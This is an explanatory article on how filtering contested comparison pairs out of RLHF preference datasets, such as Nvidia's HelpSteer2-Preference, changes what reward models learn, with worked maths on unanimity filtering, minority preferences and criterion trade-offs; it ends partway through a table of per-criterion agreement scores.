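# How removing contested comparison pairs changes what reward models learn to value

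## What agreement filtering is and how preference datasets apply it

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and an AI system's response and returns a single number estimating how much people would like the response. Developers use that number in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a late stage of training in which a chatbot's underlying language model learns to write responses that score highly. The chatbot therefore tends to pick up whatever its reward model values, including the reward model's mistakes. Developers also use reward models to rank finished systems.

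The reward model learns from people. Annotators, many of them paid contractors, read a prompt with two candidate responses and mark the better one. The prompt, the responses and the annotator's choice make up a comparison pair, and a preference dataset holds from a few thousand to more than a million pairs.

Annotators often disagree about which of two responses is better, and a pair they disagree on is called a contested pair. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) cites agreement rates from earlier projects: 76% for summaries and 73% for answers to general instructions. Many developers remove contested pairs before training, or keep them and delete the dissenting votes. Both practices are forms of agreement filtering.

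Annotators may disagree because one of them misread the prompt or missed a factual error, or because the responses differ in something like tone or length, where careful people want different things. A filter that uses only the votes cannot distinguish these cases. If people agree more readily about whether an answer is correct than about whether it is pleasant to read, filtering would tilt a dataset towards correctness and away from taste. A group that is usually outvoted would also lose its influence on the dataset. The size of these effects depends partly on the details of the filters, which vary a good deal.

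### How a reward model learns from pairs

Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that the probability of preferring response A to response B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r(A) - r(B)) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Here *r* is the reward and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a three-point lead gives 95%. Because only the difference matters, developers can interpret a score only by comparing it with the score of another response to the same prompt.

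Training minimises a loss, a number that measures how badly the model's scores fit the annotators' verdicts. For each pair the loss is

$$L = -\log \sigma(r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected}))$$

The loss is 0.31 if the model scores the chosen response one point above the rejected one, 1.31 if it scores it one point below, and 3.05 if it scores it three points below. Training adjusts the model's scores to reduce the total loss across the dataset.

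The formula takes one winner and one loser. When five people have voted on a pair, the developers must either feed in each vote separately or combine the five votes into one verdict, which is the step where most of the filtering happens.

### How developers measure agreement

Raw percentage agreement overstates how consistent annotators are, because two people flipping coins would agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If *p* is the share of cases on which two annotators agree and *c* is the share expected by chance, then kappa is (*p* − *c*) / (1 − *c*). Two annotators who agree on 75% of either-or choices, where chance agreement is 50%, have a kappa of 0.5. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0.

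Nvidia has published several carefully documented preference datasets, and its researchers measure agreement with a weighted version of kappa. In *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) explain that their annotators scored responses from 0 to 4, and that a disagreement between 0 and 4 should count far more than one between 0 and 1. The weighted version therefore penalises each disagreement by the square of its size. The researchers chose a two-person measure over one designed for larger panels because their roughly 1,000 annotators rarely worked on the same set of samples.

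### The forms that filtering takes

Outlier-vote removal deletes individual votes but keeps the item. HelpSteer2 collects ratings of single responses rather than comparisons, but Nvidia modeled the procedure for its later comparison data on it. Three annotators rated each response. If their helpfulness ratings differed by more than two points, two more people rated it, and Wang and colleagues then kept only the three ratings most in agreement. The final label doesn't reflect the deleted votes, so an item that split three to two can appear unanimous in the training data.

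Pair removal discards the whole item when its votes differ too much. The HelpSteer2 researchers dropped every prompt whose remaining helpfulness ratings still differed by more than two points, about 10% of the samples. Across all stages of quality control, they and their annotation vendor, Scale AI, excluded roughly half of the annotations collected.

Researchers remove near-ties for a more mechanical reason: the usual loss needs a winner. *ResponseRank* (2025), which studies how to learn from how strongly annotators prefer one response over another, uses MultiPref, a public dataset with four votes per pair. Ties made up 26.32% of the annotations and were ignored in both training and testing. Shen and colleagues removed the ties from a dataset of votes by users of a public chatbot-comparison site. Meta's engineers report in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) that they filtered out samples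 with similar responses before training their reward model. Shen and colleagues note that annotators agree less when two responses are closer in quality, so filtering out similar responses probably removes many contested pairs even without measuring disagreement.

A tie in an averaged dataset is ambiguous, though. The average is zero whether every annotator was indifferent or half preferred one response and half preferred the other.

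Some researchers go further and keep only strong preferences. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) is about how chatbots should use what they remember about a user. Participants could rate a response as "slightly better" or "much better" than another, and ten of them came back three days later to judge the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. The "slightly better" judgments were not very consistent between the two visits, so the researchers tested their models only on the "much better" ones. This supports filtering, because a preference that a person reverses within three days looks more like noise than taste. However, ten people is a small sample, and the other filters mostly target stable differences between people rather than unstable preferences in one person.

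The bluntest method removes annotators. As part of its quality control, HelpSteer2 discarded the work of people whom the vendor considered "untrusted" or who consistently had low agreement with others. Such a rule excludes careless workers, but it can also exclude careful workers whose tastes are consistent but unusual. It deletes all their votes, including those on pairs where they would have sided with the majority.

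Developers can also use agreement to screen annotators before they start work. For *HPSv3* (2025), a reward model for generated images, twenty professional artists first labelled 600 image pairs, with an 80% rate of convergence. Candidate annotators then had to judge at least 16 of 20 pairs from that set correctly.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes excluding annotators whose own answers are inconsistent, a gentler screen that would keep those who consistently disagree with others. It also proposes a softer option that reduces the influence of contested items by multiplying each item's loss by a weight. The weight is lower when answers vary a lot, either between annotators or within one annotator's own answers.

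### Nvidia's recipe, step by step

HelpSteer2-Preference, which Nvidia released in October 2024, combines several of these filters. It is a useful example because the researchers published their exact rules and counts, and Nvidia reused the rules in 2025 on a dataset more than four times the size.

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, had Scale AI send each pair to between three and five annotators, who worked independently. Each annotator chose one of six scores:

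- −3, −2 or −1 if Response 1 was much better, better or slightly better;
- 1, 2 or 3 if Response 2 was slightly better, better or much better.

A seventh option, "Neither response is valid", covered pairs so bad that choosing between them would be pointless. The researchers left zero off the scale to discourage noncommittal ratings and make people look harder at small differences.

Under the guidelines, annotators were to choose "slightly better" (a score of 1 or −1) only if the responses were equally correct and followed instructions equally well, and the difference was minor "or a matter of personal preference". "Much better" was for cases such as one correct and one incorrect answer, or major differences in readability.

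The processing then runs as follows.

1. Find the three votes closest to one another and discard the rest.
2. If the highest and lowest of those three differ by more than two, drop the pair.
3. Average the three votes and round to the nearest whole number.
4. If the result is zero, leave the pair out of training.

The table applies these steps to some sets of votes. The second and fourth rows are the researchers' own examples.

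| Votes cast | Three closest | Spread | Average | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 2 | 1, 1, 2 | 1 | 1.33, rounds to 1 | Enters training as "slightly better" |
| −1, −1, 1 | −1, −1, 1 | 2 | −0.33, rounds to 0 | Stays out of training |
| −1, 2, 3 | −1, 2, 3 | 4 | none needed | Leaves the dataset |
| −3, −1, 2, 3 | −1, 2, 3 | 4 | none needed | Leaves the dataset |
| −3, −3, 2, 2, 3 | 2, 2, 3 | 1 | 2.33, rounds to 2 | Enters training as "better" |

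Together, the spread rule and the zero rule require the three retained votes to agree on direction, though Wang and colleagues describe them as separate checks on confidence. The scale has no zero, so a negative and a positive vote differ by at least two, and by exactly two only when they are −1 and 1. The spread rule drops any set with a wider gap. The only mixed sets left are (−1, −1, 1) and (−1, 1, 1). Their averages, −1/3 and 1/3, both round to zero, so the zero rule drops them.

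The converse also holds. Three votes on the same side are each between 1 and 3 in size, so they never differ by more than two and their average size is never less than one. A pair with three retained votes therefore reaches training if and only if all three favor the same response.

Whether a contested pair survives depends heavily on how many people voted on it. With three votes, a single dissenter is enough to remove the pair. With four, a two–two split always removes it, while a three–one split usually survives because the dissenter's vote is the outlier. With five, at least three people must have favored the same response. Three votes on the same side never spread by more than two points, and three votes that include both sides never spread by less than two. A five-vote pair therefore always survives, however strongly the other two people objected, unless there is an exact draw for the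 closest three votes. In the last row of the table, for example, two annotators thought Response 1 much better, but the pair enters training as a clear win for Response 2.

So the recipe deletes a pair with a mild two–one split over personal preference but keeps a pair with a sharp three–two split after removing the minority votes. Pairs with five votes are probably not a random sample, because the researchers collected these votes alongside the HelpSteer2 ratings, and HelpSteer2 added annotators only for the items on which the first three disagreed most about helpfulness.

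### How much the recipe removes

The spread rule removed 10% of the pairs. Nvidia later listed the dataset's size at that point as 9,125 pairs. The zero rule removed 22% of these, leaving 7,118 pairs, with 6,766 for training and 352 for validation. These figures imply that the original collection had about 10,100 pairs and that the two rules together removed roughly three in ten.

Many of the pairs that survive filtering reflect only mild preferences. Pairs with an overall verdict of "slightly better" for one response or the other made up 33.3% of the data before the zero rule and about 43% of what remained after it. These mild preferences survive as long as the retained annotators share them. The recipe therefore removes only the tastes that vary from one annotator to the next.

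Weighted kappa was 0.489 for the raw votes, which Wang and colleagues call moderate. It rose to 0.843 after they kept the three closest votes and applied the spread rule, and to 0.878 after they dropped the zero averages. They take the first increase as a sign that removing outliers effectively improves agreement.

Some of that rise is built into the procedure. If three annotators picked among the six scores at random, their raw kappa would be zero, but all three votes would land on the same side for a quarter of the pairs, and the recipe would keep those pairs. Weighted kappa on the remaining pairs would be between 0.77 and 0.86, depending on whether −1 and 1 count as one step apart or two. Nvidia's annotators were far from random, and their raw kappa of 0.489 describes how far they agreed about these responses. A figure of 0.878 after filtering would be hard to avoid even with much worse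 annotators.

Surviving the filter does not give every pair equal influence, either. The researchers' best-performing loss multiplies each pair's loss by its preference strength:

$$L = -m \log \sigma(r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected}))$$

Here *m* is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". For the same error in the reward model's scores, a "much better" pair therefore has three times as much influence on the training update as a "slightly better" pair. Wang and colleagues say the weighting also makes the model less sensitive to annotation errors, which they expect to be more common among slight preferences. In addition to the outright removals, the weighting acts as a partial filter that favors strong preferences.

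### Why the designers filter

The main argument for filtering is that it reduces noise. A reward model that sees near-identical pairs with opposite labels may learn nothing from them, or learn something false. Shen and colleagues describe an ideal in which "annotator disagreement serves as a filter for low-quality preference data". HelpSteer2-Preference discards the votes furthest from the rest to avoid interference from outliers. It also drops pairs with widely spread votes, because the true preference can't be estimated confidently, and pairs whose votes average zero, because a low-confidence label may add noise. Its reward model scored somewhat higher on a standard benchmark with the filters than without them.

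These reasons assume that each pair has a true preference and that votes are imperfect measurements of it. That assumption is sound for arithmetic or historical dates but weaker elsewhere. In HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues at Nvidia say that they set the threshold at two points to balance the amount of data they kept against its noise, and they concede that annotators can also disagree because of "inherent subjectivity or individual preferences", not only because they misunderstand the task.

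Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) were more direct about removing subjective tasks when they applied the same method in the next dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference*. The final collection had 40,476 pairs. More than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions took part, and the material now included science, programming and thirteen languages other than English. Weighted kappa was 0.890. The researchers excluded pairs with a large spread in ratings because they took it as a sign that either annotators had missed something important or the task was "overly subjective".

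This filtering seems at odds with their case for collecting human preferences. They argue that rules can check mathematics and code, so human feedback matters most for responses that are hard to verify, such as an engaging story, with its creativity, pace and plot. Readers would probably disagree about those qualities. They often agree about stories too, so the recipe keeps some of these pairs, but it removes the ones on which readers disagree.

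The 2025 version made two small changes. A single vote for "Neither response is valid" removed the whole pair, whereas in 2024 the researchers had excluded only the vote. Nvidia also published the pairs with zero averages, which it still excluded from its own training, so others can examine what that rule removes.

### How common the practice is

Other groups filter in similar ways but discard very different shares of their data. *Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of pairs covering text, images, video, audio and 3D objects. Each pair has a written criterion for choosing the better response, and three doctoral students labelled the pair by that criterion. The researchers discarded 23% of the items because the criterion was invalid and another 15% because the three labels conflicted, which left 3,725 pairs. The 15% is striking because the annotators had been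 told what to judge, and because the benchmark's stated aim was to capture the personal preferences that ordinary preference data miss.

Filtering can remove a much larger share of the data when the subject is a matter of interpretation. One task in *MER 2026* (2026), an emotion recognition competition, is to predict which of two descriptions of the emotion in a video people prefer. The organisers collected 1,000 samples, asked three annotators about each, and allowed ties. They kept only the 380 samples with a consensus, then removed one whose consensus was a tie, which left 379.

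*Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025), a Meta benchmark of prompts that combine text and images, uses a looser rule than Nvidia's. It excludes a comparison if the three annotators gave three different answers or if the majority called it a tie. A two–one split in favor of one response therefore stays in, whereas Nvidia's recipe would have removed it.

Yasunaga and colleagues did much of their filtering earlier, through the annotation instructions. During a pilot, some annotators flagged ambiguous or subjective problems, such as whether a puddle on a garage floor was water or oil. The researchers rewrote the guidelines to focus on major, objective errors. The share of comparisons without disagreement rose from 0.63 to 0.75, and unanimity about correctness rose from 0.61 to 0.75, without any votes being discarded. But if the new wording also discouraged judgments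 of taste, an audit of discarded pairs would miss those judgments because they were never recorded.

Three of these collections and the memory study's "much better" pairs are used to test models. Filtering test data cannot change what a reward model learns, but if a test contains no contested comparisons, developers can't see from it that a model handles them badly.

Training data is also filtered, sometimes very strictly. Nine to nineteen people judged each pair in the image dataset behind *HPSv3*, and for most of its sources the researchers trained only on pairs with more than 95% confidence between annotators. They acknowledge that preference is inherently subjective and therefore set no fixed standard for how annotators should choose, so the filter kept pairs on which annotators agreed while following their own tastes.

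More recent pipelines partly rely on other models to decide which pairs to keep. For *HPSv3++* (2026), the successor to HPSv3, people labelled about 309,000 image pairs. A general vision-language model and the original HPSv3 reward model then checked the human labels. About 212,000 pairs remained after this check, prompt cleaning and deduplication, so the two models account for only part of the reduction. HPSv3, which was trained on pairs with near-total agreement, thus helps decide which new human judgments look like errors.

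*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a large text dataset that its developers also filtered with language models and trained reward models. Performance improved when they re-annotated discarded data and put it back, and they write that "not all discarded preference pairs are incorrect or useless".

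## What filtering does in theory to the learned reward

Developers' filters differ in detail, but an idealised version is enough to show their effect on a reward model. In this version, developers ask *n* people about each pair and keep it only if they all prefer the same response. Nvidia's recipe works this way for pairs with three votes.

### The arithmetic of unanimity

Suppose each annotator independently prefers response A to response B with probability *p*. All *n* choose A with probability *p*ⁿ, and all choose B with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The pair survives if either happens, and the odds that a surviving pair carries the label "A is better" are

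$$\frac{P(\text{label A} \mid \text{kept})}{P(\text{label B} \mid \text{kept})} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^n$$

The logarithm of the odds, or log-odds, is therefore *n* times what it was before filtering.

If a filter keeps only pairs on which three independent annotators agree, a pair that splits people 70/30 is kept 37% of the time. The labels that remain favor the popular response by 343 to 27, or about 93/7. A pair that splits people 95/5 is kept 86% of the time, and the odds that its label favors the popular response rise from 19:1 to 6,859:1.

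Now suppose that half of a dataset consists of taste pairs that split people 70/30 and the other half of correctness pairs that split them 95/5. After filtering with panels of three, taste pairs make up only about 30% of the data. Larger panels have a stronger effect:

| Annotators per pair | 70/30 pairs that survive | Their labels after filtering | 95/5 pairs that survive | Taste pairs' share of the data |
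|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 70/30 | 100% | 50% |
| 3 | 37% | 93/7 | 86% | 30% |
| 5 | 17% | 99/1 | 77% | 18% |
| 9 | 4% | 99.95/0.05 | 63% | 6% |

The filter reduces the number of taste pairs and makes people appear to agree more about those that remain. Out of 1,000 taste pairs with one vote each, about 300 would carry the less popular label. After filtering with panels of three, 27 would.

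### Why the ranking can survive

Filtering would be harmless if a single reward function *r* described everyone. The Bradley-Terry model sets the log-odds of preferring A to B equal to the difference between their rewards, and filtering would multiply every difference *r*(A) − *r*(B) by *n*. The reward *n* × *r* would then fit the filtered data perfectly and rank every response as before. The smaller share of taste pairs wouldn't matter either, because a reward that fits every pair perfectly is the best fit whatever the mix of pairs.

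The larger scale does matter once developers train a chatbot on the reward. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) set out the standard result in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. Training rewards the chatbot for high scores and penalises it for drifting from the model it started as. In the ideal outcome, each response's probability is proportional to its starting probability multiplied by e^(β*r*), where β sets how strongly training favours high scores. Suppose two responses start out equally likely and β is 1. If the reward model learned from every vote on a pair that splits people 70/30, the chatbot gives the popular response 70% of the time. If the reward model learned only from unanimous panels of three, the figure is 93%.

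A developer could correct for this by dividing the reward by three. But Nvidia's recipe has no single correction factor, because its pairs have three to five votes. With five votes, the label almost always follows the majority, which multiplies the log-odds by 1.9 for a 70/30 pair and by 2.3 for a 95/5 pair.

### When annotators want different things

The harmless case depends on all annotators sharing one reward function. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied preferences that depend on *hidden context*, meaning anything that affects an annotator's choice but isn't given to the reward model, such as who the annotator is or which criterion they had in mind. They proved that with hidden context, ordinary Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by their Borda count, which here means a response's average probability of beating the other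 candidates.

Training raises or lowers a response's score until its predicted average win rate matches its actual one. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the response that wins more often on average gets the higher score. The proof assumes unlimited votes, evenly spread comparisons and a separate, freely adjustable score for every response.

Agreement filtering violates the second assumption because it removes more comparisons from some pairs than from others. This can change which response gets the highest reward, as a constructed example shows. Suppose 60% of annotators rank three responses A > B > C, and the other 40% rank them B > C > A. A then beats both B and C 60/40, while everyone prefers B to C. The table gives the Bradley-Terry rewards that best fit these votes, with C's reward set to zero.

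| Response | Average win rate | Reward from all votes | Reward from unanimous panels of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 1.24 | 3.21 |
| B | 70% | 1.55 | 2.88 |
| C | 20% | 0 | 0 |

Trained on all the votes, the reward model scores B highest, which everyone ranks first or second. After filtering, it scores A highest, which 40% of people rank last. Only 28% of the panels that compare A with B or with C survive, and their labels favor A by 77/23 instead of 60/40, so the filtered reward behaves more like majority rule. In this pattern of rankings, filtering changes the top response only when A's supporters make up between about 58% and 67% of annotators. Below that range B wins with or without filtering, and above it A does.

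According to *Differential Voting* (2026), the Bradley-Terry loss follows the majority on a single pair but behaves like a Borda count across many pairs. Halpern and Micha note in their survey that many developers replace the votes on each pair with a single majority label before training. This produces the Copeland rule instead, which ranks responses by how many head-to-head majority contests they win. In the example, A wins both of its contests, so the Copeland rule also puts it first.

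The Borda result isn't obviously better. Halpern and colleagues explain that it favors compromises that few people strongly dislike, and critics say this rewards bland responses over distinctive ones. A reader who wants chatbots to have some character might prefer the filtered result. Choosing between the two means deciding whose preferences should count and how, and a developer who filters to remove errors may not realise they are making that decision.

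### The student who needs the grant

Neither rule accounts for how much a choice matters to each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with an imagined chatbot that helps American high school students apply to college. Its developers ask users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a federal aid program for low-income students. Most users come from high-income families and would rather see something else, so the chatbot learns to leave the grant out, even though the students who depend on it lose far more than the majority gains.

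Suppose that 80% of users have high incomes, and that seeing the information makes each of them one unit worse off but makes each of the others ten units better off. Including it benefits users by 1.2 units on average, but 80% of the votes go against it. The reward model learns the wrong ranking even with every vote included, so filtering isn't the original cause of the error.

Filtering removes most of the evidence that anyone objected. With panels of three, 52% of such pairs survive, and their labels are 64 to 1 against the grant information instead of 4 to 1. In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) cite Siththaranjan and colleagues' work when they warn that a weak majority preference can override a minority with much more at stake.

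Siththaranjan and colleagues acknowledge that giving extra weight to strong feelings has its own risk, because catering to the people with the most extreme preferences "could be quite dangerous". They also prove that no method can always recover average benefit from comparisons alone, however many it has, because a comparison records which response someone prefers but not by how much.

### How outlier removal can reverse a label

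Nvidia's scale from −3 to 3 records how strongly annotators prefer a response, but Wang and colleagues' recipe keeps only the three scores closest to each other. Suppose three annotators mildly prefer Response 2 and give a score of 1, while two strongly prefer Response 1 and give −3. The average of all five scores is −0.6, which rounds to −1, or "Response 1 is slightly better". The recipe discards the two scores of −3, so the pair enters training with a score of 1, or "Response 2 is slightly better".

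Of all the ways five annotators can split three to two on this scale, only this one and its mirror image would get the opposite label if all five scores were averaged. In seven others, the average leans against the recipe's label but rounds to zero, so averaging all five would have kept the pair out of training.

The disagreement may also come from a factual error rather than from differences in taste or minority preferences. Nvidia's guidelines give factual errors as a reason to choose "much better", so the two people who chose −3 may have noticed one that the other three missed. Outlier removal is meant to protect the data from careless annotators, but in that case it would keep the ratings of the three who missed the error.

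### Trade-offs between criteria

Even if everyone shared one reward function, a real reward model would have to learn it from limited data. It would also have to score unseen responses based on features of their text, whereas the Borda proof assumes it can give every response a separate score. It therefore needs to learn how much weight each criterion has relative to the others.

A reward model learns how to weigh two criteria most directly from pairs in which each response is better on one of them. These pairs are also more likely to be contested. Suppose that, other things being equal, 70% of annotators prefer a more detailed answer and 70% prefer a warmer one, and that the two effects add up as the Bradley-Terry model assumes. When one response has both advantages, 84% of annotators prefer it, and panels of three are unanimous on 61% of such pairs. When each response has one advantage,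 annotators split evenly, and panels are unanimous on only 25%. If the two kinds of pair start out equally common and the filter keeps only unanimous pairs, the first kind makes up 71% of the remaining data. Detail and warmth then tend to appear together in the winning response, and a model with limited data could attribute part of one's effect to the other.

A second problem is that a small filtered dataset can't distinguish a 95/5 preference from a 99/1 preference. The filter turns odds of 19 to 1 into 6,859 to 1, so a dataset with as many training pairs as HelpSteer2-Preference (6,766) would contain about one dissenting label even if every pair were a 95/5 pair. The size of the reward gap the model learns then depends mostly on whatever limits its scores, such as stopping training early or penalising large values.

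Filtering can change the balance between criteria. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 pairs, half of them 70/30 taste pairs and half 95/5 correctness pairs, and each pair differs on only one criterion. The true reward gaps are 0.85 for taste and 2.94 for correctness, a ratio of about 3.5. Suppose also that the total loss includes a modest penalty of five times the square of each gap. With one vote per pair, the model learns gaps of 0.84 and 2.83, a ratio of 3.4. After filtering with panels of three, it learns gaps of 2.37 and 4.53, a ratio of 1.9.

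Filtering removed most of the taste pairs, but taste still gained weight relative to correctness. This happened because the surviving taste labels are more lopsided than people's real preferences, while the penalty keeps the correctness gap far below the 8.83 that the filtered labels imply. The exact numbers depend on the penalty, but the example shows that a smaller share of taste pairs doesn't necessarily reduce the weight the model gives to taste. The added weight favors the majority's taste. When a criterion splits people evenly, a single reward gives it no weight, with or without filtering.

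Training only on unanimous pairs doesn't guarantee that the learned reward will match unanimous preferences. Halpern and Micha's survey includes a proof that when the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, training can produce a reward that scores one response below another even though every annotator prefers the first. One set of weights has to fit every comparison, and the weights that fit best overall can misorder a pair on which everyone agrees. The proof doesn't show how common such cases are.

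### The case for treating disagreement as noise

All of this assumes that a 70/30 split means 70% of people want one thing and 30% want another. It could instead mean that everyone has the same mild preference and sometimes answers the other way. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* provides a little evidence on this from repeat judgments, in which returning participants chose the same side again in 68.0% of their 75 comparisons. They did so for 73.9% of the preferences they had first called "much better" and 58.6% of those they had called "slightly better".

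Someone who picks their usual side with probability *q* will repeat their choice with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)². A repeat rate of 58.6% implies a *q* of about 0.71, so one person's slight preferences vary about as much as the labels on a pair that splits annotators 70/30. Where this inconsistency fully explains the disagreement, unanimity filtering works as its designers hope and cuts the share of mistaken labels from 30% to 7%.

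Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, offer the most developed mathematical argument for filtering. They begin with the fact that most datasets contain one label per pair. If a share *p* of repeated votes would favor the labelled winner, the ideal loss would count both labels in proportion, while the actual training loss counts only the winner. For a reward gap of Δ between winner and loser, the difference between the two losses works out as

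$$L_{\text{expected}} - L_{\text{training}} = (1-p)\,\Delta$$

They then take the average squared difference across the dataset and write it as

$$\text{MSE} = \left[\text{Var}(p) + (E(p) - 1)^2\right] \times E(\Delta^2)$$

The first factor is small when *p* is high on average and varies little from pair to pair. Lin and colleagues conclude that developers should train on pairs with large, consistent reward gaps. To find such pairs, they train a first reward model on all the data, measure the gap it assigns to each pair (the "preference difference"), and discard the pairs with the smallest gaps. They consider it too expensive to collect enough votes to estimate *p* directly. For pairs with *p* between 0.3 and 0.7, they calculate that estimating it to within ten percentage points would take between 28 and 97 votes per pair, depending on the desired confidence.

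The formula has two weaknesses. Selecting pairs with large gaps reduces the first factor but increases the second, which is the average squared gap. The mean and variance that Lin and colleagues report for one of their models imply that the second factor rose from about 2.8 to 4.5 after filtering. Splitting the expression into two factors also assumes that *p* and Δ are unrelated, but in their setup *p* is the logistic function of Δ. If *p* is exactly that function, the difference between the losses is zero for a 50/50 pair, peaks at 0.28 for a pair split about 78/22, and then shrinks. By that version of the argument, moderately contested pairs are the problem and near-ties are harmless.

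The argument also compares the two losses only on the retained pairs, so it shows how closely training on those pairs approximates the ideal loss on them, but not what the model would have learned from the discarded pairs. In practice their filter helped, but performance fell when they kept less than about half of the data. They suggest that the model had then learned "a relatively simplified preference".

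The theorem assumes that disagreement is noise. Lin and colleagues model repeated votes on a pair as flips of the same biased coin, with the bias set by one reward function that everyone shares. Their check on the method has the same limitation because it used only one judge. GPT-4 judged 512 pairs twelve times each and was more consistent on pairs with larger gaps. This is good evidence that one judge is less consistent when gaps are small, but it can't show whether different people would disagree for stable reasons.

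A separate line of theory supports majority voting when the model of how people answer is wrong. *How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2022) compares training on every label with training on one majority label per item. If the model is correct, using all the labels is better, because with *m* labels per item the variance of the estimate falls in proportion to 1/*m*, compared with 1/√*m* for majority voting. If the model is wrong, for example because some annotators are more careful than others, the all-labels estimate stops improving as *m* grows, while majority voting keeps improving at its slower rate.

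That is an argument for cleaning labels, since developers rarely know how reliable their annotators are. However, Cheng and colleagues assume that all annotators apply the same underlying rule and differ only in how noisily they apply it, so their result covers careless annotators but not annotators with different values.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give a more precise condition for when it is safe to ignore the source of disagreement. If hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every response, ordinary preference learning ranks responses by their average benefit. This condition seems plausible for slips of attention but less so for taste, because a joke or a political opinion probably divides people more than a plain factual answer does.

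### What comparisons alone cannot reveal

Several recent results show that ordinary preference data usually doesn't make it possible to remove noise while keeping disagreements that reflect differences in values. Halpern and Micha's survey explains that one comparison per person can't distinguish a population that is indifferent between two responses from one that is evenly divided between strong opposing views, because both produce a 50/50 split.

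The Bradley-Terry model can't represent the difference either. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, point out that it can express disagreement only by moving the two rewards closer together. Keeping a contested pair in the data therefore teaches the model that the responses are about equally good, which may not be what either group thinks. This is a crude way to record disagreement, but it limits the model's confidence, and removing the pair removes that limit.

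An alternative is to predict both an average and a spread for each response's reward, so that a divisive response can have a wide spread. Fang and colleagues prove that comparisons alone can't determine these values, because doubling every average and every spread leaves all the predicted votes unchanged. They solve this by adding rough ratings of individual responses, such as good, normal or bad. Two quality thresholds are enough to determine both values.

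More information about each person also helps. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reviews a proof that pairwise votes from mixed annotators can't identify the types of people behind them, and that doing so requires rankings of three or more responses. Halpern and Micha's survey describes related results in which two comparisons from the same annotator are enough, given some assumptions about how preferences relate to features. All these results rely on linking several judgments by one person. A dataset that stores only a final label for each pair has lost those links, whether or not its developers filtered out the contested pairs.

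When choices are linked to the people who made them, contested pairs are the most useful ones for telling those people apart. Poddar and colleagues built a reward model that infers a user's preferences from a few of their earlier choices. For one experiment, they removed the pairs on which all their simulated users agreed, the opposite of agreement filtering, because those pairs give no information about how users differ. In another experiment, two simulated users agreed about the best and worst of four kinds of pet but disagreed about the middle two. A standard Bradley-Terry reward model was 95% accurate on the full set of comparisons and 63% accurate on the contested ones, while Poddar and colleagues' model reached 100% on both. The standard model's high score on the full set came from the pairs on which the users agreed.

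Some information about disagreement can be recovered without knowing who voted. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models to predict a range of scores for each response, using a dataset in which some annotators had chosen the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. The share of variation that the models could explain from the text was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but it fell to 0.53 for the mixture, revealing a conflict that wasn't recorded in the labels.

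On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers, a standard reward model trained on the mixture preferred the harmful response 25% of the time. A model that scored each response by the low end of its predicted range of scores did so 13% of the time, but was two percentage points less accurate on helpfulness. Responses that did well on one criterion and badly on the other had wide ranges, so this method gave them low scores. The method depends on conflicting labels in the training data, and an agreement filter removes many of them.

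*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) proposes a different way to keep the disagreement, by training several reward functions instead of one so that the share of functions that prefer a response matches the share of annotators who do. The paper proves that a small set is enough for a close match, and that the number needed depends on the accuracy required, not on the number of annotators.

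They also show that a developer can drop extreme reward functions from the set without losing too much accuracy. A function counts as an outlier if it disagrees with the population much more often than the best single function does. If the best function disagrees with a typical annotator 30% of the time, another function has to disagree more than 60% of the time to be an outlier. This rule would keep an ordinary minority viewpoint, so it is much gentler than Nvidia's outlier removal, which can delete a minority's votes one pair at a time.

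The method would not work on filtered data. When a pair's label is unanimous, the target share is either 0% or 100%, so every function in the set should prefer the same response. If the training data contain only such pairs, a single reward function can match them all, and nothing in the data would lead the functions to differ.

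## Which criteria survive, from annotation records

Agreement filtering shifts a dataset towards correctness only if annotators agree more about correctness than about length, tone or format. Several groups have published relevant records, including agreement scores for individual criteria, annotators' instructions and written reasons, and samples of contested pairs that researchers sorted by hand.

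### Agreement on each criterion

HelpSteer2's annotators rated every response on five criteria: helpfulness (overall quality), correctness, coherence, complexity (how much education a reader needs) and verbosity. Wang and colleagues measured weighted kappa on each criterion at three stages, the last being the two-point filter on helpfulness.

| Criterion | Kappa at first | After improvements | After the final filter | Gain from the filter | Correlation with helpfulness |
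|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.472 | 0.715 | 0.793 | 0.078 | 0.94 |
| Helpfulness | 0.465 | 0.706 | 0.791 | 0.085 | 1 |
| Verbosity | 0.342 | 0.536 | 0.548 | 0.012 | 0.06 |
| Coherence | 0.169 | 0.387 | 0.428 | 0.041 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 0.293 | 0.416 | 0.427 | 0.011 | 0.18 |

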